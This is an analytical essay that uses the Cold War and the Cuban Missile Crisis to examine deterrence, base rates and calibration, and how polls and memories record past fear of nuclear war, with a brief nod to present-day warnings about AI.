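# Using the Cold War fear of nuclear war to judge present-day catastrophic risk

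## Nuclear deterrence, the crisis of October 1962 and the idea of a base rate

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that followed the Second World War and ended around 1990. For much of that time each side had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other's cities, and many people expected that somebody would eventually use them, but nobody did. Historians generally agree that the world came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, after an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba.

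People now cite that history when they argue about how far to discount fears of a new catastrophe, since earlier generations feared a nuclear war that did not happen. Miron's *Will AI Destroy the World?* compares present warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) with a 1946 warning from the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, Albert Einstein's group, that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". Civilization has survived the eighty years since, and people draw two opposite lessons from this.

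One view is that the fear was always out of proportion. The political scientist Mueller (2009), in *Atomic Obsession*, argues that nuclear weapons have had at best a quite limited effect on history and have mostly wasted money and effort. Mueller (2018) puts the American bill for the Cold War arsenal at $5 trillion to $10 trillion. On this view, the superpowers had enough reason to avoid a third world war even without the bomb, because they remembered the second and feared where even a conventional war might lead. The historian DeGroot, in *Dismissing Doomsday*, recalls a student who went further. Asked in class when the world came closest to nuclear war, the student answered "NEVER!", because no nation would be stupid enough to use such weapons. If that is right, each generation overestimates the risk of its own catastrophe, and people should heavily discount the next warning.

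The other lesson is that the danger was real and the outcome partly luck. The historian Sherwin (2012), in *One Step from Nuclear War*, concludes that the dangers of October 1962 were greater than people understood at the time, and calls good luck "an indispensable ingredient" of the peaceful ending. In a review of sixty years of scholarship, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Morgan (2023) traces a shift from early accounts of a brilliant American victory to recent accounts of a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe. If these recent accounts are right, people had good reason to be afraid, and the absence of war is weak evidence that the risk was low.

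Both camps agree that nuclear war was avoided, but they disagree about how likely it was. The outcome alone cannot settle this, because peace would have been the more likely result even if the chance of war had been one in three. The two lessons are also partly compatible. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, a historian of extinction fears observes that nearly every generation has thought it would be the last, but holds that Cold War fears of nuclear war rested on real threats.

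### How deterrence is meant to work

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable nuclear retaliation. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Wohlstetter (1958) argued that weapons deter only if enough of them can still hit back after the enemy has struck first, and that a large force parked on a few exposed airfields might not meet this condition. He therefore rejected the assumption that attacking is suicide once both sides have the bomb. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving the attack at around one in a million.

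A simple inequality shows where Rovere and Wohlstetter disagreed (the symbols are not Wohlstetter's). Let G be what the attacker hopes to gain, L the damage that retaliation would do, and p the probability that the retaliation arrives. The attack is not worthwhile if p × L is larger than G. Rovere focused on L, which is enormous, while Wohlstetter focused on p, which depends on whether the retaliatory force can survive the first blow, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. If each of those five steps has a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, all five succeed only about 59 percent of the time.

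Strategists call a force that can get through the whole chain a second-strike force. Missile submarines are the standard example, since an enemy cannot destroy them in advance without finding them. *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* (D'Ambruoso, 2023) explains that when both sides have such forces, the "loser" of a nuclear war can still do the "winner" more damage than any country would accept. Theorists named this condition the nuclear revolution because neither superpower could sensibly hope to win a war against the other.

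A threat also has to be believable. A government that has just lost its cities might well retaliate, but it is harder to believe that a government would start a nuclear war for an ally and lose its cities as a result. The French leader Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this problem, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who cannot credibly promise certain war over a distant city can still credibly take a step, such as moving troops or stopping ships, that starts a process neither side fully controls. If that step raises the chance of nuclear war by even two percentage points, the added expected loss is very large, and the opponent may back down to avoid it.

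At least in quarrels short of national survival, the threat therefore works only if events really might get out of hand, so a leader who removed every such risk would also remove the threat. Part of what the opponent fears is an inadvertent nuclear war, one that begins through a false alarm, an accident or a loss of control, without any leader's considered decision to start it. Similarly, Wohlstetter noted that keeping more armed bombers in the air protects them from a surprise attack but increases the hazard of an accident. D'Ambruoso, who thinks deterrence has worked well and still does, describes the chances of nuclear war as usually low but never zero. Sceptics cited in the same article think deterrence is less secure, because accurate weapons and better surveillance make retaliatory forces easier to destroy. Whether deterrence is the reason no such war has happened is a separate and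 harder question.

### The two arsenals in 1962

In 1962 the balance between the superpowers was far from the symmetry of deterrence theory. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kristensen and Norris), *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012) and *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein) give somewhat different totals for the weapons, but all three show the imbalance.

| Count | All US warheads | All Soviet warheads | US weapons ready for use | Soviet weapons ready for use |
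| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kristensen and Norris | more than 25,500 | about 3,350 | about 3,500 | perhaps 300–500 |
| Norris | about 26,400 | about 3,300 | more than 3,500 | about 42 long-range missiles and 160 bombers |
| Bernstein | about 27,000 | about 3,000 | about 3,000 in a first salvo | about 250 in a first salvo |

The ready figures are much smaller than the totals because most of the American warheads were for battlefield use. Even so, Norris estimates that the 3,500 American weapons had an explosive yield of about 6,300 megatons, and that a single one-megaton explosion in or near an American city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

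The Soviet Union was short of missiles that could cross an ocean. It had more than 550 shorter-range missiles for use against Europe, and some of the same types could reach the United States from Cuba. This was one of the reasons Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, sent them there. Morgan weighs five possible motives and ranks two highest, narrowing the gap in long-range weapons and protecting Cuba, whose communist government under Fidel Castro had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Khrushchev also resented the 15 American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border.

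According to Sherwin, Khrushchev's reasoning about Cuba's defence relied on deterrence. He assumed that the Americans could destroy most of the missiles there but could never be sure of destroying all of them, and that the threat of one or two bombs on New York would be enough to deter an attack.

### The crisis in order

Khrushchev and Castro secretly made their agreement in July 1962. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, American intelligence noticed a general build-up of Soviet arms in Cuba, and on 4 September President John F. Kennedy publicly warned against bringing in offensive weapons. On 14 October a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, took photographs clearly showing missile sites under construction. Kennedy saw the evidence on the morning of 16 October.

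For the next six days the president and his advisers, known as the Executive Committee or ExComm, argued in secret about what to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted an air strike followed by an invasion. Others preferred stern warnings. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade legally presupposes a state of war. Bernstein finds from recordings of the meetings that Kennedy, the defense secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy all agreed that the missiles did not realistically add to the military threat. The problem was that Kennedy had said publicly that the United States would not allow them. Bernstein also faults the group for so quickly passing over secret diplomacy, which they could have tried first.

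In *Radio and Television Report to the American People on the Soviet Arms*, broadcast on the evening of 22 October, Kennedy (1962) told the country about the missiles, some of which could reach Washington or Mexico City. He announced the quarantine and made a plain deterrent threat that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". He also made a threat closer to Schelling's kind, promising not to risk worldwide nuclear war "prematurely or unnecessarily" but adding that the country would not shrink from that risk if it had to face it.

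The quarantine took effect on 24 October. Khrushchev called it an act of aggression and said Soviet ships would keep going, but some turned back over the next two days. The American navy stopped others, found no offensive weapons aboard and let them through. Work on the missile sites continued. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range bombers and missiles, went to DEFCON 2, the alert level one short of war. On the evening of 26 October, a long, emotional letter arrived from Khrushchev. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that tightens as the two sides pull, and implied that the Soviet Union would remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade.

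Saturday 27 October was the worst day. In a second letter, Khrushchev also demanded the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. A Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot, and Kennedy's advisers prepared for an attack on the island within days. Several other things went wrong that day that neither leader knew about or controlled, and some stayed secret for decades. Kennedy decided to answer the first letter as if the second had not come, and in his formal reply he offered the promise not to invade. That evening his brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone.

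Dobrynin's cable to Moscow about that meeting, available in translation from the National Security Archive, records the other half of the bargain. Robert Kennedy warned that once American planes began to return fire, a chain reaction would start that would be very hard to stop. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that if that was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. But withdrawing the missiles would take four to five months, and the president could say nothing about it in public for fear of splitting NATO. Kennedy asked for a reply the next day, and called this a request rather than an ultimatum.

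Khrushchev replied over Radio Moscow on 28 October that the Soviet Union would dismantle the missiles and take them home. The Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November, according to Norris's chronology, though accounts of the crisis often end with Khrushchev's reply. In the meantime, the two governments argued over Soviet bombers in Cuba, and Kennedy ended the quarantine on 20 November, once the Soviets had agreed to remove them. The Jupiter missiles left Turkey in April 1963.

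For about 25 years most of the world did not know of the promise about Turkey. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) portrayed him as refusing any exchange. Its editor, the former Kennedy speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, admitted at a conference in Moscow in 1989 that the diary behind the book had been "very explicit" about the deal and that he had cut the passage. The U.S. State Department summary still describes Robert Kennedy as merely indicating that the Jupiters were to go anyway. Someone judging the crisis in, say, 1975 would have believed that firmness alone had made the Soviets retreat, and could easily have concluded that firm threats were safer than they were.

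### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

Estimating risk from stories like this one requires some concepts from forecasting. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. It is the starting point for a new estimate.

Suppose a builder promises to finish a new kitchen in eight weeks. If 14 of the last 20 kitchens in the neighbourhood ran late, the base rate of lateness is 70 percent, and a prudent customer starts from that figure and adjusts it for whatever is unusual about this kitchen. But perhaps only 30 percent of this builder's own jobs ran late, and perhaps 90 percent of kitchens in houses with old wiring did. The new kitchen belongs to all three classes. To choose a base rate, the customer has to argue about which past jobs resemble this one in the things that cause delay, because the choice can't be made by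 calculation alone.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the builder has said "90 percent sure" about fifty deadlines and met thirty of them, the builder was right only 60 percent of the time and is overconfident. One missed deadline would not have shown this, since a perfectly calibrated builder who says 90 percent still misses one in ten.

The base rate for nuclear war depends heavily on the reference class, which could be the years since 1945, confrontations between nuclear-armed states, or past predictions of doom. Miron instead uses forecasts about technology that turned out wrong. The examples include the atomic scientists of 1946; Ken Olsen, the computer executive who in 1977 saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home; and Clifford Stoll, the astronomer who in 1995 dismissed online commerce. This is a poor base rate for two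 reasons. A list made up only of failed forecasts has a success rate of zero by construction, however accurate forecasts are overall. Olsen and Stoll also expected too little of a new technology, so their cases hardly support the view that people expect too much.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People's fear of nuclear war, their estimate of its probability, and its actual probability are separate matters, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. In the late 1950s, strong feeling about nuclear war existed alongside low estimates of its probability. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), the last people alive wait in Australia for the fallout from a northern war, and Sherwin mentions reports of audiences sobbing at the 1959 film version. Between the book and the film, Wohlstetter observed that most critics of American defence policy shared with its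 defenders the assumption that a general thermonuclear war was "extremely unlikely". Wohlstetter argued that this assumption was too comfortable because the nuclear balance was precarious.

The audiences and the strategists were different people, but the same person can fear an event strongly and think it unlikely, as many nervous airline passengers do. The phrase "perceived risk" tends to obscure this because it covers both how likely people say a danger is and how much they say it worries them. Someone who told a pollster in 1962 that they were very worried about nuclear war had not said that they expected one, so it would be a mistake to score the answer as a failed prediction.

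The probability of war is the hardest of the three to determine, because history ran only once. A workable definition is the share of repetitions that would have ended in war, with each starting from the actual situation, including the facts that no participant knew. Nobody can run these repetitions, but investigators can look for near misses, events that could have led to nuclear use but did not, and argue case by case about how close each one came.

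This suggests starting with what people expected, using polls and forecasts made at the time because later memory is a poor substitute. The next steps are to compare generations and then to score the expectations against events. The danger itself needs separate evidence, starting with October 1962 and continuing through later false alarms and crises. Once those episodes have been graded, it makes sense to attempt an estimate of the annual probability of nuclear war and to ask how much it should change in light of more than eighty years of survival. The comparison with AI belongs at the end, first of the fears and then of the dangers, because any weakness in the nuclear estimate will carry over into it.

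## Finding out what people expected at the time

The best evidence of what people expected is a survey in which a cross-section of the public answered a fixed question on a known date, before anyone knew how things would turn out. News reports and diaries are more vivid, but it is hard to tell how typical the people in them were. In October 1962 the press carried scattered reports of panic-buying of food, but readers could not tell from them whether one household in three was stocking up or one in fifty. A survey can measure such proportions. The main weakness of surveys is that small changes in wording can change the answers, so anyone using an old poll should note the exact question, the dates of the interviews, who took part and how many had no opinion. The surveys below are all American, and finding out what people in the Soviet Union expected would require other evidence.

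### Gallup's question about another world war

Between 1950 and 1965, the polling company Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether they expected another world war within five years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) lists the results of 21 of these surveys. Four of them show how far opinion moved.

| Date of survey | Yes | No | Don't know | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
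| March 1951 | 76% | 16% | 8% | Korean War |
| August 1959 | 19% | 56% | 25% | Lull in tension |
| September 1961 | 53% | 34% | 13% | Berlin crisis |
| April 1963 | 24% | 58% | 18% | Some months after the missile crisis |

Most Americans therefore expected a world war when polled in March 1951, but not when polled in August 1959. The changes are much too large to be sampling error, which is about three percentage points for a sample of a thousand, and all four samples were bigger than that. The share saying yes could also rise quickly, as it did from 19 to 31 percent between August and October 1959, and from 34 to 47 percent between May and July 1960. A writer can make the public of the 1950s look terrified or calm by choosing which month's poll to cite.

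Gallup also changed the wording of its question. In 1951 it asked whether the United States would "find itself in another world war" within one year, and then within five. From October 1953 it usually asked whether "we are likely to get into" one. A cautious person may find it easier to agree that a war is likely than that it will happen. The share saying yes rose from 46 percent in April 1953, under the old wording, to 56 percent that October, under the new, even though the Korean armistice came in between. The rise may be due to the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August, or to the new wording, and we can't separate the two effects using these figures. Comparing 1959, 1961 and 1963 is safer because Gallup used the same wording each time.

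The series has no reading from the missile crisis. The nearest ones come from thirteen months before it and about five months after. Smith thinks fear of war probably peaked in the last week of October 1962, but points out that no national data exist to confirm this.

In a general Gallup survey from 19 to 24 October, 25 percent of people named Cuba as the country's most important problem, hardly more than in September. On the night of Kennedy's speech, Gallup also ran a special poll of 553 adults who had heard it. *The Cuban Missile Crisis: 40 Years Later* (Gallup News Service, 2002) describes this sample as nationally representative. Of these adults, 84 percent approved of the blockade and 4 percent disapproved. But their approval doesn't show whether they expected war, because someone can approve of a blockade while expecting it to lead to war or while being sure that it won't. Smith reports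 that nobody has found a copy of the questionnaire.

In its September survey, Gallup asked a more relevant question, whether sending American troops to overthrow Castro was likely to bring "an all-out war between the United States and Russia", and 51 percent thought it was. About half the public therefore already believed that one of the options Kennedy's advisers would soon debate would probably lead to such a war. This doesn't mean they expected one, because the question was conditional on an invasion, which most people opposed.

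By the following April, only 5 percent expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure Gallup recorded for that question in the 1950s and 1960s. Smith concludes that the outcome of the crisis lowered people's fear of war. The two governments had come close to war and avoided it, and many Americans seem to have found this reassuring.

### Two Illinois towns in the crisis week

The closest thing to a measurement of the public mood during the crisis is a survey by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago. In March 1962, NORC had tested a questionnaire about mental health in four Illinois communities. When the crisis began, it sent interviewers back to the most prosperous and the most economically depressed of the four. Between 27 October and 4 November, they reached 547 of the 1,126 people NORC had sampled there in March and asked them many of the same questions.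 The original report is Caplovitz's *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (1963), and Smith later returned to the same data.

| Measure, for the week before the interview | Spring 1962 | Crisis interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought about the atomic bomb or fallout | 27% | 65% |
| Thought about their health | 67% | 52% |
| Thought about death | 37% | 29% |
| Average score for negative feelings (0 to 24) | 5.7 | 5.8 |
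| Average score for positive feelings (0 to 12) | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The share of people who had thought about the bomb more than doubled from the spring figure, which Caplovitz rounds to 28 percent, and 93 percent had thought about the world situation. Every personal topic on the list, from money to marriage, was on fewer people's minds. Negative feelings such as loneliness, boredom and restlessness barely changed on average. Positive feelings, such as pride in a compliment or pleasure at having accomplished something, declined, yet the share calling themselves very happy rose from 23 to 28 percent.

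The interviewers also asked directly about war. Forty-five percent thought the Cuban situation had reduced the chances of war between the United States and Russia, and 28 percent thought it had increased them. When asked whether there would be a war within the next few years, 38 percent said yes and 47 percent said no.

Only 11.5 percent of the sample had changed their activities in any way because of Cuba, including the 4 percent of the sample, about twenty people, who had taken some step for their safety or survival. One of them was a 34-year-old mother who bought supplies for the basement after her children came home with a typed list of what a family of four should stock. Among people who drank, 21 percent said they had been drinking more often than usual and 4 percent less often.

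These findings do not fit the usual picture of a nation close to panic. That picture comes partly from later memories and partly from students whom researchers questioned at the time. Some students at the University of Michigan did describe feeling numb and helpless. Both sets of findings can be true, because students at a large university and residents of two small Midwestern towns are each a small and unusual part of the public.

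The timing of the interviews is a bigger problem. Caplovitz treats the first two days, when NORC reached only 76 people, as the period when the outcome was still uncertain. Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance on the second of those days, so even fewer people must have answered before the settlement. About six in seven of the interviews took place after those two days. NORC hoped to solve this by asking about the past week, but for someone interviewed on 4 November, the past week began on 28 October, the day of the settlement. The timing most affects the answers about the chances of war. A person who had expected war on 27 October and felt relieved on 1 November could truthfully say that the chances had gone down, so the 45 percent figure does not show that people were calm at the peak of the crisis.

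Some evidence suggests that the reaction was mild even early on. The 76 people reached in the first two days reported only slightly more physical symptoms of anxiety, and slightly more negative feelings, than they had in March. On Caplovitz's index of worry about Cuba, they differed by only ten percentage points from the people reached in the last four days. Some people stayed frightened after the news improved, including a 43-year-old woman who on Monday 29 October still spoke of "the war that is going to come". But the early group was small, and its members were older, poorer and less educated than the people reached later.

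That last difference nearly misled the researchers into seeing an effect of the crisis. In the October interviews, people reached early were unhappier than people reached late, as you would expect if the crisis had depressed people and the settlement had cheered them up. But NORC had also interviewed the same people in March, and Caplovitz found that the early group had already been unhappier then, before the crisis.

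Caplovitz acknowledges other weaknesses. March may have been a poor baseline, since people may feel different in late winter than in autumn. The team wrote the October questionnaire in a great hurry and forgot to ask directly how worried people had been at the height of the crisis. Caplovitz instead estimated this from two other questions, which asked how worried people's acquaintances were and whether the person felt the same way. On this measure, about 38 percent were very worried by Caplovitz's count and 35 percent by Smith's, and another 30 percent were not particularly worried.

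The study therefore supports the modest claim that, within days of the crisis, few people in two Illinois towns reported serious distress or had prepared for war. *Kennedy Library Releases New Report on Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), the John F. Kennedy Library's press release for a longer version of Smith's study, credits the whole country with "grace under pressure" at the peak. The study, which the library's foundation had commissioned, cannot support that description, and no national polls exist that might have justified it.

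### What later surveys found

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, by the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), is the broadest summary of the surveys from the first four decades after Hiroshima. It reviews more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults, and separates what people believed from what they felt and what they did.

People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one-third on average, and people in a Chicago survey put it at one-half. Both surveys were done in the early 1980s, when tensions were high, and neither city is representative of the country. In a 1983 national Gallup poll, about a quarter of people thought nuclear war within ten years was very unlikely, a quarter thought it fairly unlikely, and a quarter thought it fairly likely. The rest thought it very likely or had no opinion.

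The share of people who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the early 1980s. Lyons's *The Gallup Brain* reports a figure of 52 percent a few months after the missile crisis. In the early 1950s a clear majority still thought the military could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, but that confidence had gone by the 1980s.

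Fiske combines the two beliefs. If a nuclear war has a one-third chance of happening and would almost certainly kill you, you have roughly a one-third chance of dying in one. Someone who heard the same odds from a cancer doctor would normally be very upset. But in surveys the typical American reported thinking about nuclear war rarely and worrying about it little. When interviewers raised the subject, people described fear, terror or sadness, and 77 percent favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Beyond voicing support for a freeze, most took no action, such as writing to their representatives, signing petitions, or joining or giving money to organisations working on the issue.

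### Why belief, feeling and action came apart

One explanation is that people were more frightened than they admitted, even to themselves. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this psychic numbing, and others called it denial. Clinical interviews give the idea some support, because some people revealed deep fears of nuclear war in them, but Fiske notes that those people were not typical of the public. The idea is also hard to test, because its defenders can count calm answers as well as anxious ones as evidence of fear. Depth interviews with a representative sample might have settled the matter, but by 1986 nobody seemed to have done them.

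Fiske gives more weight to political efficacy, the sense that one's own actions can influence events. Most people thought that nothing they did would make nuclear war less likely, and they may have been right. The exceptions fit this account, since they had found something they thought would help. Anti-nuclear activists thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could prevent it but not survive it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed the opposite. Most people also take little part in politics on any subject, so their failure to campaign on this one needs no special explanation.

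A low sense of influence explains inaction better than it explains the lack of worry, since people often worry about things they cannot change. How people pictured nuclear war may explain some of their calm. When researchers asked what images came to mind, people gave about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more about ruined buildings and barren land than about the injured. Hiroshima survivors talked almost entirely about human suffering. Activists had more concrete images than other people, but it is unclear whether the images or the activism came first, because people who spend several minutes a day thinking about nuclear war will probably form detailed pictures of it.

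People can evidently become more worried about nuclear war without thinking it more likely. Researchers questioned people before and after the November 1983 broadcast of *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Afterwards people thought about nuclear war more often and were gloomier about food, medical care and their own chances of survival, and some were more worried. The studies found essentially no change in how likely people thought nuclear war was, or in the policies they favoured. People who had not watched the film also thought about nuclear war more, probably because of the publicity, and the extra attention faded within several weeks.

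Researchers who study nuclear war tend to care about it a great deal, and Fiske warns that this may lead them to overestimate how much it disturbs other people. A researcher who assumes that people were distressed will search for distress they didn't show, when the simpler possibility is that most of them were thinking about other things.

Beliefs did sometimes influence what people wanted and how they acted. In Gallup's September 1962 survey, 19 percent of those who thought an invasion of Cuba would probably bring all-out war supported invading, compared with 36 percent of those who thought it would not. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that in telephone surveys from 1990, people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money. This fits the explanation from efficacy, because saving less makes sense if the future may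 not arrive, even though it cannot prevent a war. However, the link is only a correlation, and generally gloomy people might both expect war and save less.

### Wording, time limits and percentages

The most common mistake with this material is to read "world war" as "nuclear war". Gallup's five-year question did not mention nuclear weapons, so when 53 percent of Americans expected a world war in September 1961, some of them may not have expected a nuclear one. Fiske reports that in surveys since 1946, between 63 and 79 percent of Americans thought that any new major war would have to be nuclear. If 63 percent thought so in September 1961, then between 16 percent (53 + 63 − 100) and 53 percent of the public held both views. Multiplying the two figures gives 33 percent, but this assumes that people who expected war were no more likely than others to think it would be nuclear, which nobody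 has shown.

Answers also depend heavily on the time limit in the question. TIME reported a Gallup question on whether the West could live peacefully with the Russians or whether there was "bound to be a major war sooner or later", and 64 percent chose war. Because the question set no deadline, someone who expected a war in fifty years could give the same answer as someone who expected one within a year. The lifetime estimates in Fiske's review may be consistent with the ten-year answers, even though they sound much more alarming. A steady chance of 1 percent a year adds up to about 33 percent over 40 years but only about 10 percent over ten, so the same person could answer "one in three" when asked about their lifetime and "unlikely" when asked about the next decade.

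Some survey questions are leading. Around 1961 Gallup asked Americans whether "your fears about nuclear war" or fallout had affected their outlook or plans. Thirty percent described a general dread, and 11 percent said it was hard to make plans, but to answer, people had to accept that they had such fears. NORC's interviewers instead began with an open question about what had bothered people most in the past week. Cuba came up in 41 percent of the answers, but fewer than 3 percent of people mentioned surviving a war. The second figure may be too low, because the researchers put general remarks about Cuba in a separate category, and some people who made them were surely thinking about war.

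The original questionnaire is worth finding whenever it survives, because even a careful report may change a question when describing it. Caplovitz presents one set of answers as showing whether people saw a good chance of "a major war in the next five years". The wording in the questionnaire at the back of the same report is "a war within the next few years", which could include a small war or one like the Korean War. Caplovitz also lists the nuclear answers under worries, though the interviewers had asked what was on people's minds.

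A yes-or-no poll measures how many people expect war, not how likely they think it is. If everyone in a country raised their estimate of the chance of war from 40 to 60 percent, the share saying yes might go from zero to 100 percent. Suppose that everyone who said yes to Gallup put the chance at 50 percent or more, that everyone who said no put it lower, and that the undecided could have believed anything. The average estimate could then have been anywhere from 38 to 92 percent in March 1951 and from 12 to 71 percent in April 1963. These are extreme limits, and the average very probably did fall. But the ranges overlap, so a threefold drop in the share of people saying yes does not establish that their average estimate fell threefold.

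Gallup came closer to asking for a probability at the end of 1983, when 52 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50 percent or higher. Even if everyone else had put it at zero, the average estimate would have been at least 26 percent. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29 percent, which lowers the minimum average to about 15 percent.

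## Comparing generations and separating memory from record

Most people learn about Cold War fear from family stories rather than old polls. In a typical example from Smith, parents moved their child's bed into their own room after Kennedy's speech, and the father explained that "this may be the last night we ever spend alive together". There is no reason to doubt the story, but it is weak evidence that a whole generation lived in terror, because families that watched the speech and went to bed as usual had no story to pass on.

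Age adds to the distortion. Anyone who was 30 in October 1962 would be 94 by late 2026, so most living witnesses were children or students during the crisis and remember only as much of the adults' fear as they noticed at that age.

People are also unreliable about their own past feelings. When NORC interviewed people in two Illinois towns around the end of the crisis, 44 percent said they worried more than they used to, yet their average score for negative feelings had barely changed since March. Smith suspects that some of them were nostalgic for an easier past. NORC also asked which events of the previous six months had most affected them and their families, and only 7 percent mentioned national or international politics. By 1983, the crisis was the event Americans most often named when a Harris poll asked what they remembered about Kennedy. The two questions are different, so someone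 could truthfully say both that the crisis was historic and that it hardly affected their family. But when people retell the story, they can easily go from saying the crisis was historic to saying that everyone's life stopped.

Later knowledge can make people remember more fear than they felt at the time, or less. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the American public did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons as well as the missiles Kennedy described. Someone who has since read about them may remember a fear that fits the danger as historians now understand it. Knowing that the crisis ended peacefully can instead reduce the fear people remember. In a 1974 Harris survey, 53 percent of Americans called the crisis a proud moment in the country's history and 18 percent called it a dark one.

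Films also make it harder to separate memory from the record. Nichols (2025), in *Damn You All to Hell!*, describes a student in a late-2000s class on nuclear weapons asking, "What were you so afraid of?" Nichols's explanation was that the students had not seen the movies. If so, older people are partly remembering images that everyone shared, and those images may not have been most common when people most expected war. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, examined 44 American poll questions from 1980 to 1991 and found that expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982. *The Day After*, which about 100 million people watched, came out in November 1983. The exact year of the peak is uncertain because Powell combined questions that asked about very different time spans, but studies of the film's viewers also found that it did not make them think war was more likely.

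### Students in the crisis week

Much of the surviving testimony from 1962 comes from universities. The political scientist Richard Neustadt said Harvard students were "literally scared for their lives". On 24 October, the Harvard Crimson (1962) reported accounts from student editors around the country, who described students as shocked and stunned but said most felt total war "is unthinkable and will not happen". The editors were giving impressions, and the worst day of the crisis was still to come, but their report dates from the week itself.

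Twenty years later The Harvard Crimson described a small number of Harvard students who had joined a group from Yale and left for holiday homes in northern New England. It also reported that George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had helped build the first atomic bomb, cancelled his classes. A journalist would naturally look for people like these, since the many students who stayed and went to lectures make a less interesting story.

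Several hundred people demonstrated against the blockade at the University of Michigan, and a similar number turned out to oppose them. To reach less conspicuous students, the Michigan psychologists Mark Chesler and Richard Schmuck questioned 69 who had not taken part, chosen at random from introductory psychology classes. According to *Kubakrisen och studenterna* (Törnqvist 1964), a summary for Sweden's psychological defence board, 52 percent said they had felt frightened, worried or helpless when Kennedy announced the blockade, and about 65 percent were positive about his decision. Fear and support often went together, with 21 students both frightened and in favour, compared with 17 who were frightened and opposed.

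The often-quoted Michigan students who felt numb and afraid therefore described the feelings of about half of their group. Chesler and Schmuck pointed out that some of the others may also have been frightened but unwilling to say so. They also stressed that their students did not represent any larger population. Even if the 69 students were treated as a random sample of Michigan psychology students, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

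### Studies of children and adolescents

Research on children's fear of nuclear war came mostly in two bursts, one in the early 1960s and one after 1980. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack helped start the second by giving questionnaires to 1,143 students, most of them adolescents, in three American cities between 1978 and 1980. One question was "What effects has the threat of nuclear war had on you?" Many of the answers were eloquent and bleak, and most of the students were concerned about at least some aspect of the threat.

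Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, acknowledges weaknesses in this work. The schools were not a systematic sample. The questionnaire asked only about nuclear matters, so the students knew what the researchers were interested in, and nobody could tell how the bomb ranked against the students' other worries.

Two later studies show how much the form of the question matters. In May 1983 John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave 913 Californian students a list of 20 worries that included nuclear war. It ranked third, after a parent's death and bad grades, and 58 percent said they were worried or very worried about it. At about the same time, Daniel Offer and colleagues asked 356 high school students around Chicago a general question about the problems facing the world. Only about a fifth raised nuclear issues, including nuclear energy. The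 samples differ, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that only the Californian students had the words "nuclear war" in front of them. A list is a fair way to find out whether a worry exists, but an open question is better for finding out what was on young people's minds from day to day.

The strongest evidence of change over time comes from Jerald Bachman's yearly surveys of American high school seniors. Each covered roughly 16,700 to 18,900 students at about 130 schools, and nuclear war was one topic among many.

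| Students in their last year of high school | 1976 | 1982 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boys who often worried about nuclear war | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Boys who never worried about it | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Boys who thought annihilation in their lifetime probable | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls who thought annihilation in their lifetime probable | 20.2% | 36.0% |

The last two rows combine students who agreed or mostly agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be the fate of all mankind. Frequent worry among boys more than quadrupled, while belief in annihilation rose by about half. But even in 1982, most students agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

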